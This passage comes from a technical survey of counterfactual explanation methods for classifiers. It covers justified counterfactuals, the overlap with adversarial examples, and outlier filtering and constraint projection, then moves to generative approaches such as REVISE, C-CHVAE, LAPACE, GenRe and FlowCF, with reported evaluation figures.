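$$h(0)=a,\qquad h(1)=e,\qquad f(h(t))=f(e)\ \text{ for all } t\in[0,1]$$

An unjustified counterfactual lies in a connected region of the target class that contains no correctly classified training instance. With a black-box classifier, it is impossible to check every point on a path from the counterfactual to such an instance, so Laugel and colleagues use a chain of points instead, each less than a small distance $\epsilon$ from the next and all in the same class.

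Their first test, local risk assessment, looks for pockets around a factual instance:

1. Find the nearest training instance that the classifier correctly puts in the other class, and draw a ball around the factual instance that just reaches it.
2. Fill the ball with random points and classify them. Set $\epsilon$ to the largest gap between any of these points and its nearest neighbour.
3. Link all points of the other class that are within $\epsilon$ of each other. Any point with a chain to the training instance is justified.
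4. For the remaining groups, extend the search outwards, one shell at a time, to see whether they connect to a more distant training instance. Groups that never do are unjustified.

The other test, vulnerability evaluation, runs a counterfactual method on each factual instance for which more than a quarter of the counterfactuals in the ball were unjustified. It then checks in the same way whether the result connects to the training data. The evaluation covered three methods, including Growing Spheres.

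| Data and classifier | Instances with an unjustified counterfactual nearby | Growing Spheres results that were justified, high-risk instances only |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 63% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 67% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 84% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 93% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 94% |

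The middle column counts an instance as at risk if even one of the many sampled points is unjustified, so a high percentage there does not mean that most counterfactuals are unjustified. On the recidivism data, 81% of instances were at risk, but on average 27% of the counterfactuals around them were unjustified. The averages for half-moons and Boston housing were between 6% and 16%.

Even among the high-risk instances, most Growing Spheres results were justified. On the housing and recidivism data, the method did better than a random pick from the ball, which would have been unjustified more than a quarter of the time. But it never did better than the other two methods. Laugel and colleagues suggest this is because it stops so close to the factual instance. One of the others, HCLS, searches within a set distance for the point that the classifier most confidently assigns to the target class,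 so it tends to go deeper into the class and past small pockets.

A justified counterfactual can still be implausible. In the loan example, the approved region is connected and contains everyone with an income of at least 1. A path from (1, −1) to any real approved applicant can stay inside that region, so this counterfactual is justified even though almost nobody is like that. Logistic regression always gives a connected approved region, so all its counterfactuals are justified.

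The companion paper *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats closeness to the data as a separate property. It measures this closeness with a simplified LOF at $k=1$, comparing the counterfactual only with training instances that the classifier correctly puts in the same class. For one iris flower, the counterfactual from Growing Spheres had an unremarkable score of 0.82, while the one from HCLS scored 12.98. Going deep into a class thus seems to improve connectedness but reduce plausibility. In a separate iris example, with a setting deliberately chosen to make the classifier form pockets, 17.8% of the counterfactuals were unconnected.

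These are early results on small datasets, and the paper leaves high-dimensional data to future work. The percentages also vary a lot with the classifier, as the two rows for Boston housing show. Later papers add larger datasets and newer methods, but they measure other things. Oliveira and colleagues found that 20% of the counterfactuals from DiCE's genetic search were outliers on a German credit dataset, and between 83% and 93% were outliers on Adult and a Taiwanese credit dataset. A counterfactual can be an outlier and still be justified, so these figures add evidence that perturbation leaves the data but don't confirm how often it lands in a pocket.

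### The overlap with adversarial examples

Growing Spheres and adversarial attacks both look for a nearby input that the classifier treats differently, and neither requires that input to be realistic. Laugel and colleagues, who introduced Growing Spheres, acknowledge the similarity but note two differences. Attackers want to fool the classifier rather than explain it, and they usually use some knowledge of its inner workings, such as its training loss, while Growing Spheres needs no such knowledge.

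Another difference is that an adversarial example must make the classifier wrong, by changing its answer while the correct answer stays the same. The counterfactual (1, −1) is anomalous but not adversarial, because the lender's rule would approve such an applicant, and that would be the intended decision.

When Laugel and colleagues tested Growing Spheres on handwritten digits, it produced a counterfactual that an attacker could also use as an adversarial example, though the method was not designed to deceive. To turn a 9 into an 8, a person would close the lower loop. Many of the pixels that Growing Spheres changed were in the bottom left, as expected, but others were in the top right, where they make no sense. The support vector machine classified the result as an 8, but Laugel and colleagues thought a person would probably still see a noisy 9.

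Adversarial and counterfactual changes usually differ in form as well. An attacker wants the change to go unnoticed and can spread it thinly over thousands of pixels. In an explanation, people have to notice what changed, so counterfactual methods generally make a few larger changes. This makes the result easier to read, but it doesn't make the classifier's decision any more correct.

The test for justified counterfactuals may also fail to catch adversarial examples. Laugel and colleagues, who introduced the test in a 2019 paper, mention unfinished experiments which suggested that adversarial examples satisfy their definition, but they give no figures. If this is right, many adversarial examples lie in the main body of the wrong class rather than in isolated pockets, so requiring a path to real training data would not exclude them.

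### When an absurd example is good enough

The defence that Growing Spheres describes the classifier rather than reality works well for debugging. The developers learned from the stray pixels in the top right of the digit that the classifier relied partly on features unrelated to the shape of an 8 or a 9, which its high accuracy had hidden. They might never have learned this from a method restricted to realistic digits. Unjustified counterfactuals are also useful for debugging because they locate regions where the classifier's decisions have no support in the data.

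The defence fails when someone is supposed to act on the explanation. One person in the Adult dataset worked 30 hours a week, and the classifier predicted a low income. Oliveira and colleagues report that two of DiCE's four counterfactuals had this person working 97 hours a week, and the other two involved capital gains of more than $36,000. All four flip the prediction, so they describe the model accurately, but they are useless as advice.

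In 2017, Laugel and colleagues used the example of a physician with a diagnostic tool to argue for a method that needs no data. In their 2019 paper on unjustified counterfactuals, they returned to the physician example to warn that an explanation with no basis in existing medical cases would be "conceptually useless, if not very dangerous".

Advice to an applicant also has to hold when the model changes, though someone debugging the current model can ignore this. *NICE* (Brughmans and Martens, 2021) describes a loan applicant who is told to earn $8,000 more, does so, and is refused again by the bank's new model. Two models trained on the same data tend to agree where the data are dense but can differ freely elsewhere.

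### Discarding outliers

A simple repair is to keep the search but reject any candidate that looks unlike the data. In the loan example, suppose the filter rejects points further from the average than 95% of the population. The nearest approved point that passes is (1, −0.07), at a distance of 2.20 instead of 2, and savings now have to change as well. This point is at the filter's limit, so it still describes an unusual person. A minimal-change search will usually end at the limit, because going further into the data would add distance.

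ACE, the query-saving method from Guerrero and Rojas, filters by LOF. They tested it on 100 randomly chosen instances per dataset, scoring plausibility with a smoothed version of LOF in which 1 is best and measuring distance in standard deviations. On blood-donation data, ACE scored 0.85 for plausibility and Growing Spheres scored 0.33, but ACE's counterfactuals were nearly three times as far away (1.83 against 0.65). ACE was better on both measures on a diabetes dataset and a breast-cancer dataset. The two methods also search differently, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the filter.

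A filter also depends on its reference data. ACE can start from real training records or from random points that match the mean, variance and limits of the features. If the filter compares candidates only with random points drawn without the correlations between features, it cannot detect candidates that break those correlations.

The comparison by Oliveira and colleagues is cleaner, because their method, P²CE, reuses MAPOCAM's search and adds a filter. The filter is an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data into ever smaller groups. Unusual records end up alone after far fewer splits than records in dense regions.

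P²CE applies the filter during the search. Filtering afterwards would leave nothing if MAPOCAM's smallest-change counterfactuals were all outliers. P²CE continues past outliers because a larger change can lead back into the data, as when moving from (1, −1) to (1, 0.9). It can also reject a partial candidate if the forest shows that it would be an outlier whatever values the remaining features took.

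Oliveira and colleagues ran both methods on logistic regressions for 50 people per dataset and checked the results for outliers with a separate, stronger detector. On Adult, outliers fell from 16% to 2%, while the average distance rose by about a quarter and the average time rose from 1.3 to 2.4 seconds. On the Taiwanese data, outliers fell only from 8% to 6%, with almost no change in distance. The German data had no outliers to begin with. Some outliers remain because the two detectors classify some counterfactuals differently.

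### Projecting onto data constraints

Projection moves a bad candidate to the nearest acceptable point rather than discarding it as a filter does. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) defines "acceptable" by rules that forbid certain combinations of values. Some rules concern a single record, such as that no property in Manhattan has more than four bedrooms. Others compare two records: if two properties are of the same type and one has more bedrooms and more bathrooms, it can't have less floor space. An algorithm extracts most of these rules from the data, and the researchers added a few by hand.

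The method alternates between two steps. DiCE perturbs the input until the decision flips, ignoring the rules. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then looks for the closest record that satisfies all the rules. This projection can undo the flip, in which case another round of perturbation starts from the projected record.

In one of their examples, a neural network values a Manhattan condo with one bedroom, one bathroom and 679 square feet at under $1 million. DiCE enlarged the condo to 1,750 square feet, which raised the network's valuation above $1 million. But this broke the rule about floor space, which limits a condo with one bedroom and one bathroom to 704 square feet because the dataset contains a condo of that size with three bedrooms and two bathrooms. Projection cut the area to 704 square feet, and the valuation fell back below $1 million.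 The next round produced a condo with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 1,568 square feet, which broke no rule and was valued above $1 million.

This success is slightly odd, because a one-bedroom condo with three bathrooms is hardly more typical than a spacious one with a single bathroom. Rules extracted from data exclude whatever contradicts the records, so one unusually cramped condo can set the limit for all smaller ones. The rules also don't exclude combinations that are merely rare.

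Across four datasets, between 55.9% and 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals broke at least one rule. None did after projection, as the solver guarantees. DiCE searched by gradients in these tests, so the figures reflect changing features without regard to the data, not random search specifically. Asael and colleagues also tried Growing Spheres on the Adult dataset, and it found no counterfactuals.

Projection increased the distance from the original record by less than 10% on two datasets and by about 31% on a large census dataset. On the New York housing data it reduced the distance by 36% to 45%, because DiCE had gone much further than necessary. Computing time is a bigger drawback. Finding the closest acceptable record is NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. Using the solver directly took more than five hours on the census data. Asael and colleagues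 cut this to about five minutes by preparing the rules in advance, which took an hour and 43 minutes but only had to be done once. The reduced time was still seven times as long as DiCE alone took.

DANCE, a method by Bobek and colleagues, uses a softer version of the same idea. It represents the links between features as a graph, either learned from data or drawn by an expert, and penalizes candidates that violate them. An expert can inspect and correct such a graph more easily than an outlier score. But the penalty is only one term in the objective, so the method can still choose a candidate that violates a link if the reduction in distance outweighs the penalty.

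### Starting from real instances

The remaining repair takes values from real records instead of inventing them. Keane and Smyth object to "blind" perturbation and start from pairs of real records that belong to different classes and differ in at most two features. To explain a new case, their method finds the pair whose first member is most similar to it. It then copies the values of the differing features from the second member into the new case and leaves the other features unchanged. If the class doesn't change, the method tries values from other real records in the target class.

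Such pairs are rare, but a few can serve many cases. In five datasets, only about 11% of cases on average had a sparse real counterfactual of their own. Reusing pairs raised the share with a sparse counterfactual to just over 40%, and trying further values raised it to almost 94%. When Brughmans and Martens tested the approach on ten other datasets and model combinations, it found a counterfactual for only 42% of cases with random forests and 59% with neural networks.

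A follow-up, *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (Smyth and Keane, 2021), draws on many pairs instead of one. With enough pairs, the method found sparse counterfactuals for more than 80% of cases in each of ten datasets. Smyth and Keane stress that its values all occur in real records, so it would never suggest that a house needs 2.32 bedrooms to sell for more. For the same reason, they consider the usual measures of distance from the data irrelevant to their method.

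That claim is too strong, because values from real people can still form an unrealistic combination. Suppose a version of the method may change only one feature, and the closest pair is a refused applicant at (0.9, 0.7) and an approved one at (1.1, 0.7). The pair differs only in income, so the applicant at (−1, −1) gets an income of 1.1 and keeps savings of −1. Both values come from real people, but (1.1, −1) is even less likely than the counterfactual from the plain minimal-change search.

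Brughmans and Martens's NICE makes this trade-off adjustable. It finds the nearest training record that the classifier correctly puts in the other class. The simplest version returns that record unchanged. The others start from the factual instance and copy in one feature at a time from the record. At each step, they choose the feature that moves the classifier most toward the other class, either in absolute terms or relative to the distance it adds or the plausibility it loses. They stop as soon as the decision flips. In the worst case they copy every feature and end with the training record itself, so NICE always finds a counterfactual.

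If the nearest approved applicant is at (1.05, 0.3), the simplest version returns that applicant. The sparse version copies income first and stops there because (1.05, −1) is already approved, but this point breaks the correlation again. Brughmans and Martens expect this, noting that a mixture of two real records will probably fit the data worse than either record.

They compared the four versions of NICE with four other methods on ten datasets, ranking all eight from 1 (best) to 8. They also checked how often a counterfactual for a random forest was valid for a neural network trained on the same data:

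| Version of NICE | Average rank, sparsity | Average rank, closeness to real records | Also valid for the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real record unchanged | 6.01 | 2.20 | 69% |
| Mixture chosen for plausibility | 4.10 | 3.46 | 53% |
| Mixture chosen for proximity | 2.88 | 4.72 | 34% |
| Mixture chosen for sparsity | 2.07 | 4.77 | 39% |

The last column matters most for an applicant whose bank replaces its model, and there the sparse version does little more than half as well as the real record. Using only correctly classified records also seems to help. Google's What-If Tool, which returns the nearest record of the other class whether or not it was classified correctly, reached 63%.

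Using real records as counterfactuals also has drawbacks. The nearest one can be far from the input, and when Asael and colleagues looked for the nearest real record that shared the features a person can't change, the search failed in 10% to 20% of cases. The method requires access to the training data, which an outside user of a commercial classifier rarely has. If a bank returns a training record unchanged, it shows one customer's details to another.

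## How generative methods produce a counterfactual

A generative model learns from real records to produce new ones that resemble them, so a bank can show a refused applicant a realistic profile without copying another customer's. The profile also has to be close to the applicant's own and be one the bank would approve. Some methods search the model's latent space for such a profile. Others draw samples and keep a suitable one, or push the result towards regions where the target class is dense.

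*Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues) sorts generative methods by type of model, while *Robustness Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations from Generative Models* (Sahatova, De Smedt and Lu) sorts them by how they search. Methods that use the same type of model can search very differently. For example, REVISE and C-CHVAE both use a variational autoencoder, but REVISE follows gradients and C-CHVAE samples at random.

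### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a data point $x$ into a latent code $z$, and the decoder builds a data point from a code. For each data point, the encoder gives a distribution of likely codes, $q(z\mid x)$, rather than a single one. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big]$$

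The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild $x$ from its code. The second subtracts a penalty when the codes move away from a simple reference distribution $p(z)$, usually a normal distribution centred on zero. This keeps the codes packed together, so a small step from one code usually gives another code that decodes to something realistic.

A rough model of the loan data needs only one latent coordinate. Suppose the encoder averages an applicant's income and savings, and the decoder returns that average as both values. The applicant at (−1, −1) then has the code −1. Every code decodes to a point on the line where income equals savings, so no code can produce the unlikely applicant at (1, −1).

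### REVISE: gradient search in latent space

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, took Wachter's objective and moved the search into latent space. Their method, REVISE, solves

$$\min_{z}\;\ell\big(f(G(z)),1\big)+\lambda\,c\big(x,G(z)\big)$$

where $G$ is the decoder, $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the classifier $f$ moves towards the target class, and $c$ is a distance. REVISE first encodes the factual instance. It then follows the gradient of this objective through latent space, decoding the new code after each step. It stops as soon as the classifier puts the decoded point in the target class.

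In the loan example, raising the code from −1 to 1 gives the counterfactual (1, 1), which is realistic but further from the original input than (1, −1).

The distance term compares data points rather than codes, so it pulls the result towards the applicant's actual record. If $\lambda$ is too large, the search can stop before the decision flips, so Joshi and colleagues try several values. To handle features that a person can't change, such as age, they train the generative model to produce the other features given the fixed ones, and the search keeps the fixed ones unchanged.

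Joshi and colleagues give the example of a credit-card client whom a linear classifier predicted would default the next month. An earlier method, which keeps changes sparse, produced a counterfactual that raised the latest payment from 80 to 6,010 and changed the client's marital status. REVISE avoided the huge payment but changed seven features, including the number of months overdue, which fell from 12 to about 1. Joshi and colleagues consider the large payment unrealistic. The REVISE profile is not easy to act on either, since nobody can quickly undo a history of late payments.

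### C-CHVAE: random perturbation in latent space

REVISE needs gradients, so it can't explain a random forest. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, avoid this with C-CHVAE, which needs only the classifier's decisions. Its search is very close to Growing Spheres:

1. Encode the factual instance.
2. Draw random codes from a thin shell around its code.
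3. Decode each one and classify the result.
4. If none has flipped, move out to the next shell. Otherwise, return the flipped point whose code is closest to the original code.

C-CHVAE therefore also uses random perturbation, but in latent space instead of feature space. Unlike Growing Spheres, it uses a decoder to turn each random step into a complete record. For example, a random step might move the loan applicant's code from −1 to 1.03, which decodes to (1.03, 1.03). No random step in this latent space can leave the line of typical applicants, whereas a step in feature space can.

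A latent space also has fewer dimensions, which makes random search much more efficient. In the earlier calculation for a flat boundary, the nearest crossing found by random search is 2.7 times the shortest distance away with 100 features, but only 1.11 times with 10 latent coordinates. This is a rough guide, but C-CHVAE should overshoot much less than a random search over the original features.

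The search has no pruning step. Resetting features one at a time would often make the counterfactual unrealistic, as when resetting savings in (1.03, 1.03) gives (1.03, −1). Changing features together therefore keeps the result realistic but makes it hard to keep sparse.

Pawelczyk and colleagues illustrate the difference with 10,000 artificial points in three round clusters. The classifier approves any point whose second feature is above 6. For refused points in the lower right cluster, Growing Spheres changed only the second feature, and its counterfactuals ended up in the empty upper right corner. C-CHVAE could change both features together to move towards a cluster near the boundary, so most of its counterfactuals lay in dense regions.

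Measuring distance between codes also lets C-CHVAE handle categorical features, unlike Growing Spheres. The autoencoder learns which records are similar, and the decoder uses a suitable distribution for each type of feature. For example, it uses a log-normal distribution for incomes, so they can't be negative. The encoder and decoder also take the fixed features as inputs, and C-CHVAE copies these into the counterfactual. If the search leaves the range of codes found in the training data, C-CHVAE stops and reports that no counterfactual fits the data.

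### LAPACE: a path to a class centre

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, introduce LAPACE, a method that generates counterfactuals without an open-ended search. It uses a VAE that arranges its latent codes in clusters and reserves certain clusters for each class, five per class in the main experiments. They train the VAE on the classifier's predicted labels rather than the true ones, so the clusters reflect how the classifier assigns classes. The centre of each cluster decodes to a typical member of its class.

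To explain a decision, LAPACE draws a straight line in latent space from the input's code $z_x$ to the centre $z_c$ of each cluster in the target class:

$$z_\tau=(1-\tau)\,z_x+\tau\,z_c,\qquad 0\le\tau\le 1$$

It decodes points along the line, and the classifier labels them. In the loan example, if approved applicants formed one cluster, its centre would have a code of about 1.45, the group's average. When $\tau$ increases in steps of 0.05, the first approved point is at $\tau=0.85$ and decodes to (1.08, 1.08). The path ends at (1.45, 1.45). The user can choose the first valid point, which is closest to the applicant, or a later one that is more typical of approved people and more likely to remain valid if the model changes.

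If the classifier puts a decoded centre in the target class, the path ends in a valid counterfactual. Jiang and colleagues tested this on four datasets, each with a random forest and a neural network, and the classifiers labelled every centre correctly. They recommend repeating the check for any new model, since a low training loss does not guarantee that the centres will be labelled correctly.

The path ends at the same point for every refused applicant, so the endpoint is completely stable but reflects only the target class, not the person. REVISE is less stable because a slightly different input can send the gradient search along another route. When Sahatova and colleagues added a little noise to images of handwritten digits, REVISE still found valid counterfactuals, but they varied more than those from two methods that learn in advance how to change one class into another.

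LAPACE can also satisfy constraints on individual features, but this requires gradients through the decoder. In one example, it turned a 5 into a 7 with a dash through the stem. When Jiang and colleagues prohibited the dash, the method adjusted each code on the path until the pixels in that area faded.

### MCCE: sample many, then filter

*MCCE* takes a simpler approach. Redelmeier, Jullum and colleagues (2021), in *MCCE*, draw a large number of realistic candidates and then discard the unsuitable ones. They use decision trees instead of neural networks, and they build each record one feature at a time. For changeable features $x_1,\dots,x_q$, the model is

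$$p(x_1,\dots,x_q\mid \text{fixed},\,\text{approved})=\prod_{i=1}^{q}p(x_i\mid \text{fixed},\,\text{approved},\,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Their example is a 36-year-old woman who earns $68,000, defaulted on a loan last year, and has just been refused another. Her age and sex are fixed, so the method has to model salary and default. One tree predicts salary from age, sex and the classifier's decision. The next tree predicts default from the same three inputs and the salary.

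To draw a candidate, MCCE starts with the woman's age and sex and sets the decision to "approved". It follows the salary tree to a leaf, which holds a group of similar training records, and picks one record's salary at random. It then follows the default tree using that salary and picks a default value in the same way. Each value comes from a real record, but the combination is usually new. Choosing the default value based on the salary preserves the correlation between them.

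MCCE repeats this many times and runs the classifier on the results. Most candidates are valid because the trees already assumed approval, and the method drops the rest. Among the valid candidates it keeps those with the fewest changed features, then picks the one with the smallest Gower distance from the input:

$$d_G(x,x')=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\delta_j,\qquad \delta_j=\begin{cases}|x_j-x'_j|/R_j & \text{if feature } j \text{ is numerical}\\ 1 & \text{if it is categorical and differs}\\ 0 & \text{if it is categorical and matches}\end{cases}$$

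Here $p$ is the number of features and $R_j$ is the range of feature $j$. A candidate with a salary of $80,000 and the default still on record would rank above one with a salary of $72,000 and no default, because the first changes only one feature.

The sampling does not keep candidates near the applicant's current salary. Redelmeier and colleagues point out that two 36-year-old women can share one set of candidates. Only the final selection depends on what each woman earns, so the method needs enough samples for a few to be close by chance. The preference for few changes also has little effect on finely measured features. A sampled value counts as unchanged only if it matches the original exactly, which is common for a yes-or-no feature but rare for a salary recorded to the dollar.

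### GenRe: training a model to produce counterfactuals directly

MCCE generates many candidates it can't use because its model uses little of the information that distinguishes the applicant from other people. A model could instead learn to produce a suitable counterfactual for a given refused applicant. Training it would normally require examples of refused applicants paired with good counterfactuals, which ordinary datasets don't contain. In *From Search to Sampling*, Garg, Nagalapatti and Sarawagi (2025) construct these pairs.

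Their method, GenRe, starts from the distribution that an ideal set of counterfactuals would follow:

$$R(x^+\mid x)\;\propto\; e^{-\lambda C(x,x^+)}\,P(x^+\mid y^+)\,V(x^+)$$

The first factor favours points $x^+$ at a low cost $C$ from the input $x$. The second is the density of the target class $y^+$, and the third is 1 for a valid point and 0 otherwise. To imitate this, Garg and colleagues take each refused training record $x$ and pair it at random with an accepted one, choosing each accepted record with probability

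$$Q(x^+\mid x)=\frac{e^{-\lambda C(x,x^+)}}{\sum_{x'}e^{-\lambda C(x,x')}}$$

The sum runs over all training records that have the target label and that the classifier accepts with enough confidence. The formula has no density term because dense regions already contain more potential partners. If $\lambda$ is very large, the formula nearly always selects the nearest accepted record. If $\lambda$ is 0, every accepted record is equally likely.

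Garg and colleagues scale each feature to run from 0 to 1, define the cost as the sum of absolute differences, and set $\lambda=5$. If income and savings each span six standard deviations, the loan applicant at (−1, −1) is 0.56 from an approved applicant at (1.05, 0.3) and 0.82 from one at (1.5, 1.4). The formula would make the nearer one the partner about 3.6 times as often as the farther one. Any difference in a feature that must stay fixed makes the cost infinite, which rules the pair out.

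A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then learns from these pairs. It takes the refused record as input and produces a counterfactual one feature at a time, taking account of the values it has already produced. To explain a new decision, GenRe draws 10 counterfactuals and returns the one that the classifier rates most likely to be approved. This stage uses no search or gradients. Choosing the best of 10 makes a valid counterfactual likely but doesn't guarantee one.

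Garg and colleagues assume that the real model is secret and that they have only examples of its decisions, so they train a neural network as a stand-in. They use it to select training pairs and to rate the 10 samples. In their tests, the real model was a random forest. The stand-in matched its labels 77% of the time on the Adult census data and 70% on recidivism data, so a counterfactual that gets the desired label from the stand-in may not get it from the forest.

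### PPCEF: a density threshold from a normalizing flow

A VAE can produce realistic points, but it gives only a lower limit on how likely a given point is. A normalizing flow gives the density exactly, according to the model it has learned. It is a chain of invertible functions $f_1,\dots,f_K$ that turns random noise $z$ into a data point $x$. Running the chain backwards recovers the noise, and the density for class $y$ follows from

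$$\log p(x\mid y)=\log p(z)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial z_{k-1}}\right|$$

The determinant measures how much each function stretches space around the point. A function that doubles the size of every small region spreads the same probability over twice the space, so it halves the density.

Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, use this density to enforce the kind of threshold that Artelt and Hammer put in their definition. Their method, PPCEF, minimises

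$$d(x,x')+\lambda\Big[\max\big(0.5+\epsilon-p_d(y'\mid x'),\,0\big)+\max\big(\delta-p(x'\mid y'),\,0\big)\Big]$$

Here $x'$ is the counterfactual and $y'$ the target class. The first penalty applies until the classifier's probability for the target class, $p_d$, is just over one half. The second applies until the density under the flow reaches the threshold $\delta$. Once $x'$ meets both conditions, only the distance term remains, so moving farther from the original input no longer reduces the objective.

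Cross-entropy is more commonly used for the first penalty, but it keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident, which pushes the counterfactual deeper into the class. When Wielopolski and colleagues used it instead, the average distance rose from 0.45 to 0.89 on artificial half-moons and from 0.37 to 0.97 on law-school data.

The threshold is the median density of the training data. This is strict, because about half of all real records would fail the test. In the loan example, where the threshold is the median density among approved applicants, the nearest acceptable counterfactual is (1, 0.29), at a distance of 2.38. This is a little further than the point that the outlier filter allowed.

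Both conditions are penalties rather than absolute rules, so the weight $\lambda$ has to be large. At a weight of 1, only 46% of the counterfactuals for the half-moons were valid. At a weight of 100, all of them were valid, and the average distance rose only from 0.43 to 0.45.

PPCEF is a borderline case among generative methods because its flow does not generate the counterfactuals. PPCEF starts at the factual instance and follows gradients through the ordinary feature space, using the flow only to score the points it reaches. This scoring resembles the outlier penalty in DACE, a minimal-change method, but uses a learned density instead of the Local Outlier Factor.

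### Tabular diffusion: guided denoising

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, it takes a real record $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

As the step number $t$ increases, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards 0 and $x_t$ contains less of the record. A neural network learns to predict the noise in $x_t$. To generate a new record, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

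Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, start from a noisy version of the factual instance instead. At each denoising step, they shift the numerical features in the direction

$$g=\frac{\nabla\log p(y\mid\hat x_t)}{\lVert\nabla\log p(y\mid\hat x_t)\rVert}-\frac{\nabla d(x,\hat x_t)}{\lVert\nabla d(x,\hat x_t)\rVert}$$

where $\hat x_t$ is the model's current estimate of the noise-free record. The classifier needs this estimate because its own training data contained no noise. The first term pulls towards the target class $y$ and the second back towards the input $x$. Dividing by the lengths gives both pulls the same strength. If they point in exactly opposite directions, they cancel, and that step is ordinary denoising.

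Meanwhile, the denoising network moves the record towards typical data. How close the result stays to the input depends on the distance term and on how much of the original record remained after noise was added. The guidance makes the classifier more likely to assign the result to the target class, but doesn't guarantee it.

Categorical features have no gradient, since there is no small step from "married" to "single". Trying every combination is impractical, as five features with 10 categories each have 100,000 combinations. Zhang and colleagues therefore represent a category as a blend, called a Gumbel-softmax vector, such as 90% married, 7% single and 3% divorced. The blend can change gradually, so the classifier's gradient can guide it. At the end, the method picks the category with the largest share.

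### FlowCF: learned movement with a gate

Flow matching trains a model to move points from one distribution to another. Given a starting point $x_0$ and an end point $x_1$, it trains a network $v$ to predict the movement $x_1-x_0$ from each position $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$ on the line between them. The starting point is usually noise, but it can also be a real record from another class.

*FlowCF* (Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, 2026) uses refused records as starting points and accepted ones as end points, and pairs each refused record with its 10 nearest accepted neighbours. The network covers the whole distance in a single step, so its output for an applicant is close to the average movement towards those neighbours. For categorical features, the network predicts the probability of each category at the end point instead of a movement.

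This first stage changes practically every feature. In a second stage, the researchers freeze the movement $F$ and train another network, the gate, to switch off as many changes as it can. The gate gives each feature a value $g$ between 0 and 1, and the counterfactual becomes

$$x'=(1-g)\odot x+g\odot F(x)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. A gate value of 0 keeps the original value, and a value of 1 accepts the new one. The training loss adds a charge for every open gate, a charge for the size of the changes, and a penalty if the result is no longer valid. A third stage freezes the gate and retrains the movement to make the remaining changes smaller.

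When FlowCF explains a decision, it rounds each gate value to 0 or 1, so a feature whose gate is 0 keeps its exact original value. Setting a gate to 0 by hand also guarantees that a fixed feature such as age stays the same.

Furman, Marszalek and colleagues (2025), in *DiCoFlex*, also train on nearest neighbours from the target class, with a normalizing flow that produces counterfactuals in one pass. They control sparsity by changing which neighbours count as near. The distance between two records is

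$$d_p(x,x')=\Big(\sum_j|x_j-x'_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=0.01$, a difference of 0.1 in one feature contributes 0.98 to the sum and a difference of 1 contributes 1. The sum is almost a count of changed features, so the training favours neighbours that differ in few of them. But this only encourages the model to keep changes to the other features small, whereas FlowCF's gate holds those features fixed.

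The gate can make a counterfactual less plausible, because its loss contains no term for plausibility. In the loan example, the first stage might move the applicant to (1.2, 0.8). The decision doesn't depend on savings, so the gate would probably close for savings and give (1.2, −1). The third stage would then bring income back towards 1. The result is very close to the unrealistic counterfactual that the minimal-change search found.

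FlowCF needs no gradients from the classifier. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi train a surrogate model to imitate the classifier's decisions, and use the surrogate's gradients to penalise invalid results. After training, FlowCF no longer calls the classifier.

### CounterFlow: the same idea for images

An image's nearest neighbour by pixel values can be a poor match. Shifting a handwritten digit slightly to one side changes most of the pixels along its edges, although it is still the same digit. Sevellec and colleagues therefore use a VAE to choose the training pairs for CounterFlow. They encode a batch of images from each of two classes and pair each image in the first batch with the one in the second whose code is closest.

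CounterFlow doesn't use the VAE again. It works directly in pixels, so it avoids the blurring that a VAE's decoder often causes. The network also receives the original and target classes as inputs, so one model can handle every pair of classes. C3LT, an earlier method that Sevellec and colleagues discuss, needs a separate set of models for each pair.

An additional loss trains CounterFlow to change the classifier's decision. During training, the model takes a small step in its predicted direction from a random point between two paired images, and the loss depends on how strongly the classifier then favours the target class. The loss has more weight near the end of the path than near the start, where the image should still look like its original class.

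To explain a decision, CounterFlow starts with the original image and follows the learned movement to the end. Diffusion methods for images usually have to apply the classifier's guidance at every denoising step, which makes them slow. CounterFlow keeps the result close to the original without a distance term, because the network learns from the pairs to keep whatever similar images of different classes have in common. In the published examples, digits keep their slant and stroke thickness, and photographed objects keep their colour and orientation.

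### Access to the data and the classifier

All of these methods need a substantial set of training records, which Growing Spheres does not. Their demands on the classifier differ much more:

| Method | Used to train the generative model | Used for each explanation |
|---|---|---|
| REVISE | nothing | gradients |
| C-CHVAE | nothing | decisions on many candidates |
| LAPACE | decisions on the training data | decisions on points along the path |
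| MCCE | decisions on the training data | decisions on all candidates |
| GenRe | scores from a stand-in classifier | the stand-in's scores for 10 candidates |
| PPCEF | nothing | gradients |
| Tabular diffusion | nothing | gradients |
| FlowCF and DiCoFlex | decisions on the training data | nothing |
| CounterFlow | gradients | nothing |

A bank that replaces its classifier can keep its generative model for REVISE, C-CHVAE, PPCEF or tabular diffusion, since the model describes only the data. It would have to retrain the other models, because they were trained using the old classifier's decisions.

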